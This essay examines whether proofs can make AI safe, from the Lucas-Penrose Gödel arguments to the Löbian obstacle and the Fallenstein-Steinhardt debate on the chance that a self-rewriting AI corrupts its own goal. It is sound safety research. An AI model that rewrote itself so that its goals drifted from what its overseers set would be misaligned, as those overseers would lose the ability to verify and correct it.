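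A designer restricted to programs it can understand may lose the most with neural networks. It would have to give up today's most capable models or confine them behind components that it does understand. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

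### The debate over provably safe AI

Some researchers still think that AI safety should be founded on proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements set by humans. They argue that AI will soon make this feasible by automating formal verification and helping to explain how neural networks work. They call this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence.

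In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that "provable" here means the laws of physics make the harm impossible, however intelligent the adversary is. Proving this takes much more than proving that a program never sends a particular string, because it requires an accurate description of the hardware and of everything in its surroundings that could contribute to the harm.

Andrew Dickson doubts that such descriptions will be available soon. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that proofs concern systems of symbols, not the physical world, and that we should be extremely sceptical of claims that they will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. In a comment on it, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. Omohundro expects both much more powerful adversaries and AI that is much better at mathematics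 within a decade, so the slow adoption of formal methods so far may be a poor guide to their future use.

Omohundro's expectation about mathematical ability has held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

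These proofs are about software, so they do not answer Dickson's objection about the physical world. They do support a more modest goal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components in the infrastructure around AI systems. The British research agency ARIA funds formal verification teams through its Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA, *Funded projects*).

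Dickson's objection is that designers have to describe the physical world accurately enough for answers about programs to apply to it. They would still have to do this if an algorithm could decide every question about programs, so the objection does not depend on Rice's theorem.

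## 1961 to 2026: how mathematicians trust proofs, and where the comparison with an AI fails

Limits on what programs can prove would matter less if people were free of them, because a person could then establish that a program is trustworthy even when the program cannot prove it. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that people are free of these limits, and that no machine can therefore be a complete model of a human mind.

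### Lucas and Penrose

Lucas's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose some machine is a complete model of a mathematician's mind. It has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the arithmetic it can produce is the set of theorems of some effectively axiomatised theory T.
2. Gödel's method gives a sentence G that means "T does not prove this sentence".
3. If T is consistent, T does not prove G, so G is true.
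4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine cannot produce G.
5. So the machine is not a complete model of the mathematician's mind.

Adding G to the machine doesn't help, because the improved machine has its own Gödel sentence. Lucas says the same of a machine that keeps adding such sentences by a fixed rule, as in Turing's progressions.

The main reply is that step 3 begins with "if T is consistent" and step 4 drops the condition. T can prove "if T is consistent, then G", so the machine can also reach step 3. To go further than the machine, the mathematician must know that T is consistent. But if T really is the mathematician's own mind, the second incompleteness theorem prevents the mathematician from proving that T is consistent.

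It can be hard to know whether a system is consistent. In 1940 W. V. Quine published a system of logic as a foundation for mathematics. A reader who applied Lucas's argument to it would have concluded that its Gödel sentence was true. In 1942 Rosser derived a contradiction in the system. The system therefore proved every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, which was false because it was provable.

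Lucas knew of this objection from the logician Hartley Rogers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", since we withdraw them when we notice them, while an inconsistent theory proves everything. He added that a mind may argue informally for its own consistency, and must assume it to think at all. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that we could need to assume our own consistency and still be inconsistent.

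Two other replies accept that people are consistent. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that the theory matching a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. A person could then be a machine without being able to find out which one. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this does not show that Lucas has a different kind of mind.

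The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows a summary by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose a system F captures everything a certain mathematician can know by reasoning.

1. The mathematician knows that their own reasoning is sound.
2. Assuming "I am F", they conclude that F is sound, and that F with this assumption added, called F′, is sound too.
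3. They conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ captures whatever they can conclude from the assumption, so F′ proves that sentence.
5. But by Gödel's theorem, a sound F′ cannot prove it.

Penrose concludes from the contradiction that no such F exists. Chalmers instead rejects step 1, arguing that knowledge of one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. Löb's theorem supports Chalmers. Any theory that satisfies Löb's conditions and proves the reflection principle for its own proofs is inconsistent, so step 1 would lead to a contradiction for F whatever we assumed about the mathematician.

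Step 1 is also doubtful as a description of mathematicians. Drew McDermott, a critic of Penrose, gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. The proof contained a mistake that nobody exposed until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only their "unassailable" conclusions need be sound. That reply works only if mathematicians can tell which conclusions are unassailable, and many of them accepted Kempe's flawed proof for 11 years.

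In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (2020), Krajewski goes further than these replies and derives from general theorems that "Lucas's arithmetic", the body of truths Lucas's method is supposed to give us, is inconsistent. Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Artemov objected in 2026 that Lucas and Penrose were wrong to think machines cannot verify their own consistency, because a selector proof can verify a theory's consistency within the theory itself.

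### How mathematicians manage without a consistency proof

Most mathematicians rely on standard set theory (ZFC) without a proof that it is consistent, apart from proofs that assume something stronger. If people had a special insight into consistency, we might expect mathematicians to use it, but their confidence comes partly from an intuitive picture of what sets are and partly from more than a century of use without anyone finding a contradiction.

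Mathematicians also judge axioms by their consequences. Many objected to the axiom of choice after Ernst Zermelo stated it in 1904. It became standard largely because so many theorems depended on it, such as the theorem that every vector space has a basis. More recently, set theorists have studied axioms that assert that very large infinite sets exist. These axioms settle questions that ZFC leaves open, and the answers are orderly. For example, they imply that every set in a wide class of definable sets of real numbers has a well-defined length. Some set theorists count this as evidence for the axioms, much as a physicist counts a successful prediction as evidence for a theory.

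This way of choosing axioms can fail, and mathematicians have recovered from such a failure. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic. One of his axioms implied that for every property there is a collection of exactly the things that have it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell asked about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. It would be a member of itself exactly when it isn't, so Frege's axiom led to a contradiction.

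Frege's system therefore proved that 1 = 2, along with everything else. Nobody doubted that 1 and 2 are different, because people had reasons to believe arithmetic that did not come from Frege's axioms. They blamed the axioms. Russell developed a theory that sorts collections into levels. In 1908 Zermelo allowed a property to pick out members only from a set we already have, which blocks Russell's collection. Ordinary arithmetic, calculus and most of Frege's derivation of arithmetic survived. Logicians later found that the derivation needs the faulty axiom only to obtain a principle about when two collections have the same number of members, and this principle appears to be consistent.

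Lucas expected people to respond the same way to a contradiction in arithmetic itself, by concluding that they had formalised the idea of number incorrectly and trying again. A machine could also revise its axioms, as Rogers had suggested. But an agent that acted on proofs in Frege's system could have "proved" any action safe before anyone noticed the contradiction.

### Does accepting a theory commit us to trusting it?

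Mathematicians who accept Peano arithmetic (PA) usually also accept that whatever PA proves is true. According to the *implicit commitment thesis*, anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its reflection principle, which states that whatever the theory proves is true, even though the theory does not prove this principle.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) describes a formal argument for the thesis from two principles. *Invariance* means, roughly, that rewriting our axioms in a provably equivalent form does not change our commitments. *Reflection* means, roughly, that if our axioms plainly include every case of a law, we are committed to the law.

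Let φ be any sentence. For each number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", and T can prove that it does so for every n. We can therefore add all these sentences to T as axioms without changing what it proves, so by invariance our commitments stay the same. But the axioms now include every case of the law "for every n, if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". By the second principle, we are committed to that law, which is equivalent to "if T proves φ, then φ". The same argument for formulas with variables gives uniform reflection.

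The weak point is the move from every case to the law. T cannot derive the law from its cases, and someone who doubts the thesis could doubt the move for the same reason. The philosopher Walter Dean has also objected that reflection principles are equivalent to forms of induction, so accepting them requires more than accepting the original theory. For example, primitive recursive arithmetic is a theory of simple computations that allows induction only for claims a program can check. Adding uniform reflection lets it prove everything PA proves. Someone might accept the weaker theory because they distrust induction for more complicated claims, but if the thesis were true, they would be committed to that induction anyway.

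People can also accept a theory for reasons that don't extend to its reflection principle. An engineer may use a theory because its predictions have been accurate enough, without believing that all its theorems are true.

For an AI, the thesis matters mainly to the designers. If they think T is sound, they have good reason to give the agent T plus reflection for T. But the Löbian obstacle then applies to the enlarged theory too.

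### From people to machines

Lucas and Penrose argued that people can do something machines cannot, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took human success as a reason for optimism about machines. Mathematicians routinely accept a theorem because a colleague has proved it, even if the colleague is at least as capable as they are. If they have a way around the Löbian obstacle, an AI could in principle use it too, because a brain is a physical system and a program could do whatever a brain does.

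Lucas and Penrose would deny the premise that a program could do whatever a brain does, but their argument against it fails.

The argument from people leaves their method unexplained, though. In a discussion of the forum post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Paul Christiano wrote that no known formal framework captures reasoning like "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He thought a natural framework for human reasoning probably exists, which would make this gap worth studying.

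Löb's theorem limits what a theory can *prove* about its own proofs, so it may not apply to the way people trust proofs. When we believe a colleague's theorem, we judge that the colleague is probably right and accept that we will sometimes be wrong. An AI can do the same, but it then has the same kind of assurance we do, which may not be enough.

### Where people and AI systems differ

All the beliefs of an agent with a built-in proof checker for T follow from a known list of axioms, so we can write down claims that it will never prove if T is consistent, such as Con(T). Nobody can write down such a list for a person, and a person's beliefs might not fit one. The limit is therefore tighter for the agent than for a person. An AI built on a language model also has no such list, so it is closer to the human case.

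People also live with contradictions. Someone who has written down a meeting for Tuesday in one diary and Wednesday in another does not conclude that a bridge is safe. In ordinary logic that conclusion follows, because a contradiction implies every statement. An agent that acts on proofs therefore needs its theory to be consistent much more than a person does. This makes the limit more serious for the agent too, because it cannot prove that consistency in the theory itself.

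Designers could make an agent more tolerant of contradictions. Lucas considered a machine that rejects the longer of two proofs when their conclusions conflict, but objected that it would accept a rule of inference on one occasion and refuse it on another for no good reason. Another option is a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Such designs can escape Gödel's theorem, but an agent that can reject a proof it once accepted might do so only after acting on it.

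Mathematicians get much of their confidence from track records and from other people. Referees read a proof, students try to follow it, and rivals look for mistakes. An AI can use such evidence too, and developers already check the same Lean proof with several independently written kernels. This loosens the limit, because Gödel's theorem does not restrict evidence from outside T. But a track record is a weaker guide to a successor that differs greatly from anything tested. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein argues that nobody can test how an early rewrite will turn out once the AI has become far more intelligent, because a realistic test would need that later AI's resources.

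Another difference is that people rarely wait for proof before acting. Engineers used calculus for more than a century before mathematicians gave it rigorous foundations. The self-rewriting systems of 2025 and 2026 also rewrite themselves without first requiring proof. Acting without proof removes the limit completely, but it also removes the guarantee that was the reason for using proofs.

An AI has one clear advantage over people because others can inspect its code. We can prove that a program's output filter will always delete a password, but we cannot read a colleague's brain and prove that they will never reveal one. This loosens the limit for any particular successor simple enough to analyse, but it helps less with a large neural network. The network's designers can read every number in it, but they cannot yet turn them into a proof about most of the behaviour they care about.

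If an agent starts an exact copy of itself, it can prove that the copy's checker accepts the same proofs as its own. No person can be that sure about a colleague. This loosens the limit set by incompleteness, but only if the agent just needs its successor to be as reliable as itself.

But copies are poor at checking each other. Suppose each of ten human referees has a 30% chance of missing a mistake in a proof. If they read it independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million, though real referees are not fully independent, since they learn from the same textbooks. If the ten referees are identical copies of a program that reads the proof the same way each time, they all find the mistake or all miss it, so the chance of missing it is still 30%. Copying therefore weakens the outside checking that people rely on, and in this respect it tightens the limit.

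### A billion modifications

A person who trusts a few hundred theorems without proof of their soundness takes a few hundred small risks. A system that keeps rewriting itself might take many more. Suppose each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goal. The chance that the goal survives is:

| Rewrites | Chance that the goal survives |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
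| 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰ |

A 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites requires the risk at each one to be about one in 100 billion. Fallenstein gives this figure in MIRI's interview and says that machine-checked formal proofs are the only known way to become that confident.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested using a *martingale* instead, which he described as a statistical process that makes its failures happen together. For example, if all the risk comes from one shared assumption with a 1% chance of being false, the chance of failure stays at 1% whether the system makes ten rewrites or a billion. Fallenstein accepted that this method allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but thought the system would still need extreme confidence at most of them.

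*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues that proofs can have the same advantage, because a doubt about the axioms counts only once. But a doubt about the proof checker counts again each time the agent searches for a proof, because each search is another opportunity to find a bug.

Steinhardt and Fallenstein continued the argument in the comments on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem, and said he had seen no argument that an AI would be different. Programmers also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no algorithm can do so for every program.

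In reply, Fallenstein imagined a computer simulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become far more intelligent through billions of mostly small changes, while keeping its values. It uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which changes are safe. Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. The simulation might end up with very different values or stop working. Or it might work out how much confidence each change requires, realise that ordinary reasoning cannot provide it, and not make a billion changes. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach that confidence except formally verified proofs.

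Fallenstein also thought that proving facts about one particular program did not address the difficulty, which is that the first AI must approve a whole line of successors it cannot study in detail.

They eventually agreed on where they differed. Steinhardt thought there was probably some kind of reasoning, more like human thought than formal logic, that avoids Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for self-modification. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI researchers would come across it unless they looked for it.

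Later work supports part of each view. Logical induction avoids Löb's theorem, as Steinhardt expected. But its guarantees hold only in the limit, so it cannot show that a particular rewrite has less than a one-in-100-billion chance of going wrong.

The comparison with people is inconclusive, because people have never made anything like a billion changes to their own minds. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Fallenstein for MIRI, used himself as an example. He had changed from a fundamentalist Christian to a scientific naturalist and had come to treat evidence and argument very differently, but as far as anyone knows, his brain's basic learning algorithms stayed the same. Fallenstein added that evolution made relatively few changes to our brains in the last five million years, and that a self-improving AI would probably change its design much more.

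An AI also may not need a billion risky rewrites. A critic of the tiling paper asked why it would need them when people do not. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for only 80 rounds. If each of 80 changes had a one-in-10,000 chance of corrupting a goal, the goal would have a 99.2% chance of surviving them all, and good testing might be enough to keep the risk that low. Most rewrites might also be unable to affect the goal, for example if they only replace one sorting method with another. A large number of rewrites therefore tightens the limit on the risk of each one only if many of them carry separate risks to the goal. In that case, ordinary human confidence cannot replace proof.
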